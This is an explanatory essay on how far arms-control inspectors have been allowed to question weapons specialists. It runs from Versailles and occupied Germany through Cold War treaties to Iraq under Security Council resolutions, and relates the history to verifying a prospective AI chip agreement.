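# Access to specialists in arms-control verification: why it has mostly been imposed on defeated or coerced states

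## What it means to give inspectors access to people

Arms-control agreements limit or ban particular weapons, and many allow inspectors to check that governments comply. Inspectors mostly count missiles, measure radiation, put seals on valves and read plant records. Sometimes they also ask for access to people, meaning the names of the scientists and engineers who worked on a weapons programme and the right to question them.

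Inspectors had the strongest access to people in Germany under Allied occupation after 1945 and in Iraq under orders of the United Nations Security Council. Treaties among equals gave them weaker access or none. This suggests that powerful states impose strong access on states too weak to refuse it, but do not grant it to one another.

The claim that access to specialists has mostly been imposed on defeated or coerced states could easily be wrong. A single treaty among equals that let inspectors question specialists alone would count heavily against it, as would several defeated states that kept their scientists from inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty among equals, already seems to be a problem for the claim. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the convention gives inspectors an explicit right to interview staff at the plants they visit.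 The value of such a right depends on who else is in the room and who chose the interviewee, so testing the claim requires distinguishing between kinds of access.

### Why inspectors want people as well as sites

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow the rules they agreed on. Inspectors can learn much from sites and documents, but these leave gaps that only someone who was there can fill. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recorded conversations from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, gives an example from Iraq. Nuclear inspectors there had obtained a design for a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, but some of the world's best centrifuge experts could not make its details fit together. Iraq took two years to produce the man who understood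 it, and he cleared up the confusion in five minutes. Conversations also revealed that the people behind Iraq's progress reports, which described a programme under control, had not understood their own work very well. Baker and colleagues give a more general reason for interviewing people, which is that large groups find it hard to keep a secret, so even interviewees who intend to lie may contradict one another.

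None of this makes interviews reliable. A cheating government can keep its circle of accomplices small and well watched, which is why Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of interviews as unclear. It can also send the wrong people to be interviewed. One former inspector in the PNNL recordings remembered Iraqis who had learned their answers in a briefing and did not really know the subject, and said that inspectors made progress on the centrifuge programme only after August 1995.

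Ifft, in a working paper on the lessons of past arms-control agreements, distinguishes monitoring, the gathering of relevant information, from verification in the strict sense, a political judgment about compliance. Since no system delivers certainty, the standard for that judgment is what *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) calls "sufficient confidence". States normally begin by declaring what they hold and where. Inspectors can then check the declaration for correctness (whether the declared items are as described) or completeness (whether the state has left anything out). A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit that one treaty party requests because it suspects another of cheating, mainly tests completeness. States also watch each other from outside with satellites and other intelligence tools, which diplomats call national technical means.

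Access to people matters most for checking that a state has declared everything. A seal or a radiation detector can confirm that a declared container holds what the label says, but a technician who once worked at an undeclared site can tell inspectors that the site exists. Yet the classic toolkit for nuclear treaties that Mayhew and colleagues describe has four parts (sensors, tags and seals, data exchanges, and national technical means), none of which includes interviews. This fits the claim about equals, but there is also another explanation. The American–Soviet treaties limited mostly large objects such as missiles and launchers, and one can count a missile without talking to its designer. Persbo and Bjorningstad write that inspectors verifying the dismantlement of an agreed number of warheads may need access only to certain sites, activities and personnel, while complete disarmament is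 far harder to prove. The inspectors' task may therefore explain some of the variation that the claim attributes to power.

### Four grades of access

Suppose an agreement restricts the production of advanced computer chips, and an engineer named Elena has spent six years tuning the etching machines in a chip factory. Inspectors could ask for four things, ordered here from least to most intrusive.

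A **personnel declaration** is a list a state gives inspectors of the people who work or worked in a controlled field. Elena need not do anything and may never hear of it. Her government records her name and perhaps her employer, speciality and dates of service, and foreign officials keep the file. If she retired last year or moved to a firm that makes washing machines, she still belongs on the list, because otherwise a state could hide a programme by changing people's jobs.

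In an **escorted interview**, inspectors question staff with representatives of their own government present. Elena explains what her machines do while an official listens. The official can object when a question strays into trade secrets, and can also protect her from inspectors who behave badly, which is why Scher suggests supervision by the researcher's own country. But the official's presence also makes it very hard for her to say anything unwelcome. Inspectors can still learn something from such meetings. The PNNL recordings describe an Iraqi spokesman who began to sweat whenever he started on the official line, and inspectors who trained themselves to tell what an interviewee knew from what he was required to say.

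In a **private interview**, the official is absent and the inspectors choose the location. Elena now goes alone to their office or to a hotel. Her government knows that she went but not what she said, which affects her as much as the inspectors. If a secret leaks later, she cannot prove that she kept quiet. Her superiors may question her the same evening, and she has to consider that before she answers the inspectors' first question.

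An **interview abroad** is a private interview held outside the inspected country, sometimes with the person's family also brought out. Elena has to leave her job for a time, perhaps take her children out of school, and decide whether she dares to go home. Her government may lose a specialist permanently. This is the most intrusive grade of access, but not obviously the most informative. A former inspector in the PNNL recordings never thought it was a good idea for Iraq, because interviewees would have left relatives behind, and fear for them would have constrained what the interviewees said as much as an official in the room.

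A personnel declaration strengthens all three kinds of interview. Without one, inspectors may have to accept whoever the factory sends instead of asking for Elena by name. Security Council Resolution 1441 of November 2002, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*, ordered Iraq to provide a full personnel declaration and to allow both private interviews and interviews abroad. A list is also useful without interviews, since analysts can compare it with scientific papers, patents and travel records and ask why someone has disappeared from view.

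The ranking fits individuals better than states. For Elena, being named in a file is a smaller matter than being questioned for an afternoon. But a government might well prefer a dozen escorted interviews to handing over ten thousand names, because the list reveals its whole pool of talent at once and nobody can take it back.

### Four situations of the inspected state

The claim concerns two kinds of state that concede access. One is **defeated and occupied**, as Germany was in 1945. The victors hold its territory, and no national government remains to refuse them. The other is **coerced by sanctions or the threat of force**. Its government still rules, controls the police and could refuse access, but refusal would have severe consequences. In both situations, inspection usually takes the form of an imposed regime, in which victors or the Security Council set rules they do not have to follow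 themselves. The Council, for example, required Iraq to name its weapons scientists without requiring its own members to do the same.

A state that is **rolling back by choice** has decided for itself to give up a weapons programme and wants others to believe it. Openness then serves the inspected government, because refusing access would prolong suspicion. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons and, in the 1990s, gave the International Atomic Energy Agency what Mayhew and colleagues describe as "any time, anywhere" access, which the agency used to reconstruct what the programme had done. Their account concerns locations and information more than interviews, so it provides little evidence about the grades of access to people, but it shows that a state can accept very intrusive inspection without being coerced.

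States negotiating as peers work under reciprocity, the rule that each party must allow what it may demand of the others. Mayhew and colleagues regard this as a standing limit on arms control. Verification among such states is "never one-sided" and every party has something to protect, so negotiators write protocols that let inspectors do only what the text expressly permits. A delegation that wants to question the other side's engineers in private has to consider foreign officials doing the same to its own. This plausible mechanism would explain why access to specialists has mostly been imposed on defeated or coerced states, even if nobody involved wanted to humiliate them.

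Real cases can fit two situations at once. Iraq lost a war in 1991, but the victors did not occupy the country, and the ceasefire depended on Iraq accepting the Security Council's terms. A government that abandons a programme while sanctions are severely damaging its economy has made a choice and has also yielded to pressure. Anyone testing the claim could make it true by definition by classing every weak state that granted strong access as "coerced". To avoid this, it helps to ask whether the government could have refused without facing war or ruin, and whether the rules bound the states that wrote them.

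### What governments object to

Four objections come up again and again.

- **Sovereignty:** a government that lets foreign officials summon and question its citizens shares an authority that it normally holds alone.
- **State and trade secrets:** specialists know things that an opponent or a competitor would pay for, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) quotes a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency on the lasting fear that inspectors will carry out industrial espionage.
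- **Privacy and constitutional rights:** an engineer whom nobody suspects of anything may have a legal right to stay silent, or to keep her career out of foreign files, that her government cannot sign away.
- **Safety:** a list of names can guide a kidnapper or an assassin as well as an inspector, and people who talk may face reprisals at home.

The objection about secrets is part of a wider problem, the transparency-security trade-off, in which evidence that proves compliance may also reveal something an opponent can exploit. For objects and buildings, negotiators have partly solved this with managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. For instance, hosts escort inspectors throughout a visit and drape covers over missile re-entry vehicles so that inspectors can count them without studying their shape. Hosts cannot cover part of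 an engineer's memory in the same way. The nearest equivalent is Baker and colleagues' suggestion that interviewers keep to a narrow list of agreed questions. That protects secrets only if the interviewers stick to the list and somebody is there to stop them when they do not, which makes the arrangement more like the escorted interview.

### Why the question arises for chips

Most proposals for an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would control the chips that AI systems run on. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that this looks feasible because so few companies dominate the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced logic chips, ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print their finest patterns, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors who watched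 these suppliers could follow nearly every new AI chip to a known data centre. A government that wanted unwatched chips would have to build its own secret fabrication plant.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge such a plant infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. They expect this obstacle to last for some years and then weaken, because a smaller, cruder plant will be enough if dangerous AI comes to need less computing power. Even a crude plant needs people who know how to run it, and there are not many of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty built around the United States and China, estimates that the main AI hardware companies employ about a million people in total and suggests that only a few thousand of them may be crucial researchers. The first figure counts all employees, most of whom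 could not help build a secret plant, and the second is little better than an informed guess. But if the second figure is right even to within a factor of ten, a personnel declaration for **chip specialists**, the engineers and scientists whose skill is needed to make advanced semiconductors, would be of manageable length. Inspectors could look for people on it who had left a known factory for no known employer, and ask their former colleagues where they went.

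A secret plant would also create many witnesses. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about even a change to an existing chip's design, because it has to pass through several layers of approval. A hidden factory would involve far more people. Negotiators of an AI agreement might therefore want the right to question chip specialists, and some proposals already include interviews with AI researchers.

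The United States and China would come to such an agreement as peers. Neither has defeated the other, and neither could force the other to hand over a list of names. Each government is also trying to keep what its specialists know from the other, and an interview meant to show that no secret factory exists could teach the other side how to improve its own factories.

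## Occupied Germany and the Cold War treaties, 1919 to 1991

The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany in 1919, capped the German army and navy, abolished the air force and sent Allied officers into the country to make sure Germany complied. The US State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control* reproduces the articles that gave these officers their powers, which were broad on paper. Military, naval and aeronautical commissions could go anywhere in Germany as often as they wished, at German expense. The German government had to give them any documents they considered necessary, including its warship designs and gun models.

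The duty to answer the commissions' questions fell almost entirely on the German government rather than on individuals. The government attached a representative to each commission, who supplied or procured the information the officers wanted. The officers could go anywhere and must have talked to the people they found there, but none of the eight articles on the commissions gave them a right to question a designer or a foreman.

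Article 210 came closest to giving access to specialists. It entitled the aeronautical commission to a list of the personnel of all the German air services, which barely qualifies as a personnel declaration. The list covered the members of a force that the treaty was abolishing. For the aircraft industry, Germany had to list only the establishments and their locations, so an engineer who designed bombers for a private firm would not have been named.

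The inspections ended in stages. The aeronautical commission stopped work in March 1922, though a smaller committee carried on until August 1926, and the naval commission dissolved in September 1924. The military commission left on 31 January 1927, under a protocol of December 1926. The same day, Germany and the Conference of Ambassadors, the Allied body that oversaw the treaty, signed an agreement settling their remaining disputes over fortifications and war material. By then Germany had accepted its western borders in the Locarno agreements of 1925 and joined the League of Nations in September 1926, and the presence of foreign inspectors was awkward now that the Allies were again treating Germany as a partner.

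The inspectors left even though Germany had not been honest. According to the State Department's notes, holders of war material were uncooperative from the outset, and the army rearmed in secret throughout the 1920s. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, quotes a study of the arms treaties of 1919 to 1939 which found that states violated closely supervised treaties more often than those that relied on good faith. The study attributed this to the victors having imposed the supervised treaties. This means that a government under an imposed regime has little wish to see the inspectors succeed. It does not show that inspection provokes cheating, since victors send inspectors where they already expect it.

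Versailles also shows that defeat alone was not enough to secure access to specialists. Germany could not refuse the terms, yet the Allies asked for little more than a list of airmen. They may have been unable to get more through a German government that still ran the country. They may also have seen no reason to try, since disarmament in 1919 mostly meant finding and destroying guns.

### Law No. 25

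After the Second World War the Allies occupied all of Germany and divided it into four zones. The American, British, French and Soviet commanders formed the Control Council, which acted as the national government. On 29 April 1946 they signed Law No. 25, *Control of Scientific Research*, which dissolved Germany's technical military organisations and required licences for the rest of German science.

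The law treated applied and fundamental research differently. It banned applied research, meaning work to turn knowledge into industrial use or to bring it to the pilot-plant stage, on anything wholly or primarily military. It also banned it in a list of fields called Schedule A, whether or not the purpose was military. The list included

- applied nuclear physics,
- aerodynamics, aircraft structures and aircraft engines,
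- rockets, jet propulsion and gas turbines,
- ship construction, marine propulsion and underwater acoustics,
- some uses of electromagnetic, infrared and acoustic radiation.

A second list, Schedule B, named fields in which applied research required written permission from the Zone Commander, the Allied general who governed that part of Germany.

The Council was more lenient with fundamental research, banning it only if it was military in nature or needed installations whose size or special construction would make them valuable for military work. A theorist could therefore keep studying the atomic nucleus, provided the institute gave written notice first, but nobody could build a reactor. In effect the Allies controlled pure science through its equipment, much as later treaties would control missiles.

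Permitted research had to take place in an establishment that the Zone Commander had authorised. Every four months, the establishment sent a technical report with enough data for competent people to verify its results. The report gave the title, scope, possible applications, funding sources, amount spent and person in charge for each problem under study. A yearly report covered the same work in plain language. The commander could also demand a full statement of equipment or accounts, carry out inspections and take any other step he thought necessary for control.

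Article VI required all research and technical personnel of a research establishment to register with the Zone Commander, and the equally official French text calls for a list of names. This was a true personnel declaration, and a very broad one, because it covered everyone who did licensed research, whatever the subject. The same article removed senior officials and scientists who had been more than nominal Nazis, but it also said that past work on weapons was not in itself a ground for dismissal or punishment. That was sensible if the aim was an honest register, since a rocket engineer has less reason to hide his career if admitting to it will not lose him his job.

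A court could punish a breach of any provision with up to five years in prison or one to fifteen years of hard labour, and in serious cases with death or hard labour for life. It could also dissolve an establishment and confiscate its property. An unregistered technician therefore fell under the same article as a secret rocket laboratory, though the Council presumably meant the harshest sentences for people who were rearming.

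The CIA's *Research Establishments* (1951) catalogues reports that German laboratories submitted in the American zone between 1946 and 1948. A complete file included a licence application, reports every four months on past and proposed work, a register of research and technical staff, and a sheet of personal details (Form E) for each person.

Many of these people did work that had little to do with weapons. The catalogue lists Clara Helene Ahnert of Berlin as the key researcher at an establishment that studied the manufacture of fingernail preparations. A botanist was trying to extract potash and cellulose from papyrus. One institute investigated rigor mortis in fish, and a private laboratory measured the steel nails that surgeons use to set broken bones. The catalogue also lists a Berlin physicist who worked on theoretical atomic physics and meteorology, and who was presumably of more interest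 to the Allies than the others.

Only a register this broad could show that a chemist had moved from explosives to cosmetics. Someone kept the American files up to date, at least in places, noting a death in August 1948, a resignation in 1947 and a mathematician whose institute had let him go that March.

The catalogue was broad but lacked detail in places. It names 37 people at the materials testing office in Berlin-Dahlem, and nearly all of their entries are marked as having no biographic data available. They may never have completed their Form E, or the sheets may have gone missing. Either way, the Americans knew rather little about the people on the list. Inspectors could use such a list to ask for people by name, but not to work out which of them mattered.

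The State Department and the army later collected the files, and in November 1951 the CIA circulated the catalogue as a secret report and offered officials the complete set on loan from its library. American intelligence now had as a reference work a register that the Allies had created to prevent German rearmament. By then West Germany was on its way to becoming an ally. Law No. 25 did not restrict what the occupiers could do with the names, and Germans had no way to get them back.

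The law did not mention interviews, but it hardly needed to, because there was no German government to insist on having an official in the room. A Zone Commander could send for a registered scientist and question him in private. Versailles had not given the Allies this access, and the difference had little to do with the wording of either text. By 1946 the Allies governed Germany themselves, so they no longer had to work through a German government as their inspectors had in 1919.

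### Checking on scientists and learning from them

The Allies questioned weapons scientists directly. In 1945 the British held ten German nuclear scientists, including Werner Heisenberg, for six months at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. In Japan, American investigators questioned members of Unit 731, the army unit that had tested biological weapons on prisoners, and the United States shielded them from prosecution in return for their data.

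Not all of this was verification. Inspectors who verify disarmament want to know whether a programme has stopped and whether anything remains hidden, but the Americans who dealt with Unit 731 wanted its results. *Science, Technology, and Know-How* (O'Reagan, 2014) describes a much larger effort of this kind in Germany, where the United States, Britain and France all set out to transfer German science and technology to their own firms and laboratories. O'Reagan calls these transfers "intellectual reparations". The three countries both cooperated and competed, and each had several agencies at work that often did not know what the others were doing.

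People within each country disagreed about what it takes to transfer a technology. Some thought it was enough to copy German documents in bulk onto microfilm. Others thought much of the value lay in know-how, the practical skill that people pick up by doing the work and cannot easily write down. If so, a country also needs the engineers themselves.

Know-how also makes the trade-off between transparency and security difficult for interviews. That trade-off did not restrain the Allies in occupied Germany, because they wanted both proof of disarmament and technical knowledge, and Germany could not withhold either. The German and Japanese cases are good evidence of what victors can do but weaker evidence of what verification requires, because some of the access went far beyond what was needed to check that the defeated countries had disarmed.

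In practice, it is harder to distinguish questioning meant to verify disarmament from questioning meant to acquire know-how. A question about a rocket's fuel pump might test whether a witness worked on it, or it might help the questioner build a better pump. The best test may be whether the questioning has a natural end, because an inspector can stop once sufficiently confident that the programme is over, while someone collecting know-how always has a reason to ask for more.

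### Proposals to question both sides

In the late 1950s a few American researchers suggested that the superpowers open their own people to inspection. The most detailed scheme appeared in *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958), a Columbia University study of how to verify a ban on producing major weapons, above all long-range missiles.

Melman turned to people as a source of information after finding gaps in the inspection of things. In one part of the study, two professors, Derman and Klein, tested whether inspectors could detect a hidden stockpile by calculating a factory's past output. They took a plant in the American Midwest that made a precision motor-driven product and worked out how its output related to inputs that factories record anyway, such as water or electricity. In principle, inspectors could then calculate past output from old records of the inputs, but the error was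 potentially larger than they could tolerate. They could check the factory's books instead, but a government can forge books. Melman concluded that a determined state could evade, with substantial success, a system that monitored materials, machines and products but got no information from the people doing the work.

There would be many such people. Melman estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's larger countries. At about 400,000 hours of labour per intercontinental missile, or 200 working years, a secret force of that size would take 40,000 to 80,000 working years to build, and a single defector could reveal it.

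Melman's answer was "inspection by the people". A disarmament treaty would make it every citizen's duty to report violations to an international inspectorate. The inspectorate would get radio and television time to explain what a violation looks like, such as machining to the tolerances that missile gyroscopes need. Citizens would report by ordinary post, and the inspectors would continually mail themselves test letters from all over the country to check for tampering. They would also protect informants and, if necessary, help them move abroad. Finally, they would sample scientific manpower to check what people with critical skills were doing, which is one of the main uses of a personnel declaration.

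Melman wanted inspectors to have unrestricted access to places and people, and assumed that every country in the agreement would accept the same degree of inspection. The study used the United States as its model, partly so that Americans could see what they would be asking of other countries. Melman worried little about industrial secrets, on the grounds that a firm's technical lead depends more on its ability to produce new knowledge than on particular facts an inspector might learn. That may be true of a company with a large research department, but it is less reassuring for a firm whose lead depends on one secret process.

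Pollsters in six countries asked people whether they would report someone in their own country who was secretly trying to make forbidden weapons. Between 50 per cent (in Britain) and 83 per cent (in Japan) said yes, with the United States at 80. Scientists and engineers supported the proposals more strongly than the general public. Melman argued that even if only half of those who said yes acted on their answer, they would be a massive obstacle to cheating, and that such public backing could have thwarted Germany's secret rearmament in the 1920s.

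The poll is not strong evidence for that. Portnoy points out that the question asked about "someone" making weapons, so many respondents may not have pictured their own government. It is easier to approve of reporting a criminal gang than of reporting the defence ministry. The pollsters also had no data from the Soviet Union. Melman admitted that inspectors could not rely on much help from the public where people had to fear serious reprisals for dissent. The scheme would therefore probably have worked much better against the United States than against the Soviet Union, although it bound both equally in law.

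Lewis Bohn, at the American research institute RAND, had meanwhile proposed something closer to an interview, which he later called "knowledge detection". *An Assessment of Lie Detection Capability* (Orlansky, 1964), a study for the Pentagon, traces the idea to a RAND memorandum of January 1956. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) sums up the approach as looking for violations "in people, not in places".

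The scheme relies on scientists, officers and politicians in key positions, who would know if their country was cheating and most of whom can be identified. Under an agreement, inspectors would regularly question some of them, probably chosen at random, while a lie detector recorded their physical reactions. Inspectors would use suspicious results to decide where to look, but not as proof of a violation, so both sides could manage with fewer visits to factories and bases. Questioning could also uncover plans and early research, which leave little to photograph.

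Orlansky took the idea seriously but listed several weaknesses. American defence agencies had carried out about 200,000 lie-detector tests in ten years without collecting the data that would show how well the tests worked. Nobody knew whether the method would work across cultures, or on leaders who believed they were deceiving foreigners for the good of their country. A government could also keep its most prominent figures ignorant, so that their denials would be sincere.

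Supporters could answer that the inspectors would be looking for leads, so the test need not be very accurate for any one person. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 key people know about a violation. If inspectors question 100 at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one who knows. If the test catches only half of all liars, the chance of catching at least one falls to a little under 80 per cent, but questioning 200 people brings it back up to about 95. If the test also wrongly flags one honest person in ten, however, the first 100 interviews will produce about ten false alarms and one or two real ones. More interviews make up for the missed liars but do not reduce the false alarms, each of which could start a quarrel between two nuclear powers.

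According to Portnoy, the physicist Leo Szilard imagined offices where an informant could walk in with his family, make a statement and receive asylum, and another author wanted an international authority to regularly interrogate prominent scientists and engineers. In September 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev whether he would agree to turn whole populations into inspectors. Khrushchev solemnly assured him that he would sign such a proposal at any time.

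Nothing came of the idea. Khrushchev risked nothing by his promise, since nobody had presented him with a text. Portnoy wrote in 1971 that politicians and academics had almost completely ignored it after the initial stir, and noted that a 1968 book on the verification procedures discussed in disarmament talks since the war contained no hint of it. The usual objection was that no major power would let its citizens decide when to be disloyal. This applied to both superpowers, though it is often presented as a Soviet problem. Both had laws that severely punished anyone who revealed defence secrets, and both would have had to change them.

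Portnoy tried to save inspection by the people with a more limited version. Governments could veto what the inspectorate told their people, reports would go by ordinary mail, and the rival power would check each report against its own intelligence before complaining. The major American–Soviet arms treaties that followed did not include even this version.

### What inspectors could ask under INF and START

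When the superpowers finally let inspectors into each other's missile bases, they wrote very different rules. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. President Reagan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988), which sent the treaty to the Senate, lists the treaty's memorandum, which set up a data base, and its two protocols, one on destroying the missiles and one on inspections. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited the long-range weapons that remained.

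INF inspectors could ask questions only to clarify something ambiguous at a site. They had to ask through the in-country escort, a group the host government appointed to accompany them from arrival to departure, and the escort supplied the answer. If the answer did not settle a question about an object or building, the host photographed it. The question, the clarification and the photograph then went into the inspection report.

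The escort included representatives of the inspected facility, so an inspector might well end up talking to an engineer who knew the missiles, but the host chose that person. Inspectors had no right to pick a person, ask about that person's career or speak to anyone alone. This fell short even of an escorted interview, because the official answered the question, which had to be about something ambiguous at the site.

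START's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* kept the escorts, who must meet inspectors as soon as their aircraft lands and accompany them throughout their stay. The interviews mentioned in the protocol's rules on arrival are ones that journalists conduct with inspectors. American drafting still followed the INF pattern in 2009, when a clause in the US State Department's *cable 09STATE91106* again gave inspectors a right to request clarification through the escort.

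Both treaties also contain lists of people, and these too name the inspectors. Under INF, each side could list up to 200 people, and the other side could reject them. START allowed up to 400 inspectors, plus 300 monitors who continuously watched certain facilities. It required each person's full name, date and place of birth and, if available, passport number. So the superpowers were willing to exchange personal data on several hundred of their own citizens. But their governments had chosen to send these people abroad, with diplomatic protections, and neither side had to name its missile designers.

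The rest of the INF rules were just as restrictive. An ordinary inspection lasted at most 24 hours, or 32 with the escort's agreement. On most inspections, the inspectors could not operate a camera themselves. Monitors who lived near a missile plant could travel up to 50 kilometres from it, but only with permission and only for leisure. Inspectors could look inside buildings, vehicles and containers that were big enough to hold a banned missile or another item the treaty covered. They could examine anything smaller, such as a filing cabinet, only from the outside, in both the Soviet Union and the United States.

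Such rules worked because missiles are large. The hardest case was the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which made both the banned SS-20 and the longer-range, still legal SS-25. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains that American inspectors had to make sure no SS-20 was leaving the plant inside a slightly larger SS-25. Monitors at the gate could tackle this problem with measurements.

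Satellites did much of the remaining monitoring. Portnoy divides the life of a weapon into research and development, testing, production and deployment. Satellites and other remote sensors are good at detecting tests and deployed weapons, but they reveal little about work inside laboratories and factories, which is where people are most useful as sources. INF and START dealt mainly with missiles that had already left the factory. INF did ban production, but neither treaty tried to stop scientists from designing new missiles. The treaties may have had no interviews partly because the superpowers were less willing to allow them, and partly because they had less need for them, having largely kept to the stages they could monitor without talking to anyone.

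Counting the warheads on a missile did seem to require inspectors. By 1970 both countries were developing missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target, and a satellite cannot see how many are under the nose cone. An inspector standing a few feet away could count them, but Portnoy thought that neither government would allow anyone so close to its most important weapons. He therefore proposed that citizens report any forbidden deployment by post. Twenty years later START solved the problem by letting inspectors look at the front ends of deployed missiles. Although the two governments had become far more willing to show each other their weapons, they remained as reluctant as before to let inspectors question the people who built them.

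Missiles could still have been hidden at undeclared sites. In 1958 Melman had called checking old stockpiles an unsolved problem, and counting the declared missiles did not solve it. Washington and Moscow nevertheless signed both treaties without any right to interview people who might have known where any were hidden.

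## Iraq under Security Council orders, 1991 to 2003

On 15 August 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to answer every question that weapons inspectors put to it. The United States and the Soviet Union both voted for the order. Their presidents had signed START on 31 July, but that treaty gave neither side the right to question the other's missile engineers. Iraq could not demand answers from either government in return, because the order came from the Council rather than a treaty.

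### How the Council could override sovereignty

Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, and a government could usually rely on that rule to keep foreigners away from its scientists. But the article makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which deals with threats to peace. Once the Security Council finds such a threat, it can order sanctions or authorise war, and all UN members have promised to carry out its decisions. It can therefore order a state to open its laboratories or name its scientists without that state's consent.

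Five of the Council's fifteen members (the United States, China, France, Russia and Britain) can each veto such an order, so the Council cannot use Chapter VII against any of them. In effect, international law exempts the powerful states that are best placed to impose access to specialists on weaker ones.

In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 687 (1991)* under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The resolution required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres and everything it could use to make nuclear weapons. Iraq had 15 days to declare the locations, amounts and types of all these items. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would inspect the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)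 would inspect the nuclear programme.

The formal ceasefire would begin only when Iraq notified the UN that it accepted these terms, and other countries would not buy Iraqi goods until the Council agreed that disarmament was complete. Refusing would therefore have risked a new war and prolonged the ruin of Iraq's economy. The terms did not bind the states that wrote them. The resolution called Iraq's disarmament a step towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, but it sent no inspectors to Iraq's neighbours.

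Resolution 687 did not mention interviews or the names of weapons scientists. The lists of people it ordered Iraq to provide were of Kuwaitis and other foreigners who had gone missing during the occupation. A few weeks after winning the war, the victors wanted weapons, factories and documents, much as the Allies had in 1919.

### What Iraq owed the inspectors in the 1990s

The Security Council introduced access to people gradually, as it lost patience with Iraq. Both superpowers supported Resolution 707 in August 1991, two weeks after they signed START. According to the UN Security Council's summary (1991), the resolution required Iraq to respond "fully, completely and promptly" to any questions or requests from the inspectors. The duty fell on the Iraqi state, as it had fallen on the German government under Versailles. A "request" could include asking to see a particular engineer, but the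 clause did not specify who else could be in the room.

Two months later, Resolution 715 approved plans for long-term monitoring by UNSCOM and the IAEA. The UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Three Thousand and Twelfth Meeting* (1991) records the debate, in which Iraq's representative Al-Anbari complained that paragraph 16 of UNSCOM's plan again obliged Iraq to answer any question. He asked whether any other international body had such power, and how a country could answer a question that was arbitrary, irrelevant or unanswerable. He called the plan "a new type of occupation" by remote control and warned the states supporting it that they might be its next victims.

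The American and British ambassadors replied that Iraq had brought this on itself. They pointed out that it was still hiding parts of its weapons programmes and that its police had recently detained inspectors for four days. All fifteen members voted for the resolution, including China, the Soviet Union and India. Al-Anbari's warning evidently did not worry them much, and the three of his critics that held vetoes had no reason to worry.

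Chapter VII made Iraq's consent legally unnecessary, but it did not give the inspectors practical access, because Iraq's government still controlled the country. The detained team spent four days in a car park because Iraq would not let it leave with documents it had found. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq gave way after the Council's president threatened enforcement by Council members. Iraq took longer to accept Resolution 715. According to a United Nations report of 1994, it did so only on 26 November 1993, more than two years after the vote, and UNSCOM could not start its monitoring plan until then.

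UNSCOM, some of whose biologists had earlier inspected laboratories in Russia, still talked to many Iraqis. According to a United Nations report (1999), interviews were one of its five main forms of work. By the end, UNSCOM had in effect compiled its own personnel register of more than 3,500 people associated with Iraq's past weapons programmes, whom it had interviewed or knew of from documents and other sources.

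Iraq ended all cooperation in 1998, and the inspectors left that December, just before American and British air strikes. A year later the Council passed Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). According to the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation into the 2003 war, the resolution now gave inspectors access to anyone under the Iraqi government's authority whom they wanted to interview. They could not use this right until Iraq let them back in.

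### Resolution 1441, clause by clause

By September 2002 the United States was threatening to invade, and Iraq said inspectors could return without conditions. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, and Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA, met Iraqi officials in Vienna to agree on practical details. On 8 October they sent Iraq a letter setting out what they thought had been settled. It included a right for inspectors to interview "any person in Iraq" who might have relevant information, and to choose how and where. UNMOVIC's *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002) notes that Iraq's two replies confirmed most of the arrangements but left some points out.

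The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441 (2002)*, which all fifteen members supported on 8 November, made the whole letter binding without Iraq's agreement. It also gave the inspectors more access to people than any earlier resolution.

**Private interviews.** Paragraph 5 ordered Iraq to give inspectors "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access" to all officials and other persons they wished to interview, in a manner or place of the inspectors' choice. Interviews could take place without Iraqi observers "at the sole discretion" of UNMOVIC and the IAEA, so the inspectors had a full right to private interviews but could also let an Iraqi official stay.

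**Interviews abroad.** The same paragraph let the inspectors hold interviews outside Iraq and help interviewees and their family members travel. The resolution did not specify how many relatives could come, or guarantee them asylum in any country.

Paragraph 7 entitled the inspectors to what amounted to a full personnel declaration, listing everyone who was working or had ever worked on Iraq's nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes, including staff at the laboratories and factories that supported them.

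Paragraph 10 asked all UN members to recommend people to interview and the conditions for interviewing them. A foreign intelligence service could therefore influence whom the inspectors questioned, although they did not have to follow its advice.

Under paragraph 4, any failure by Iraq to cooperate fully would be a further "material breach" of its obligations, and in paragraph 13 the Council recalled its earlier warnings of "serious consequences". A refused interview could therefore become part of a case for war.

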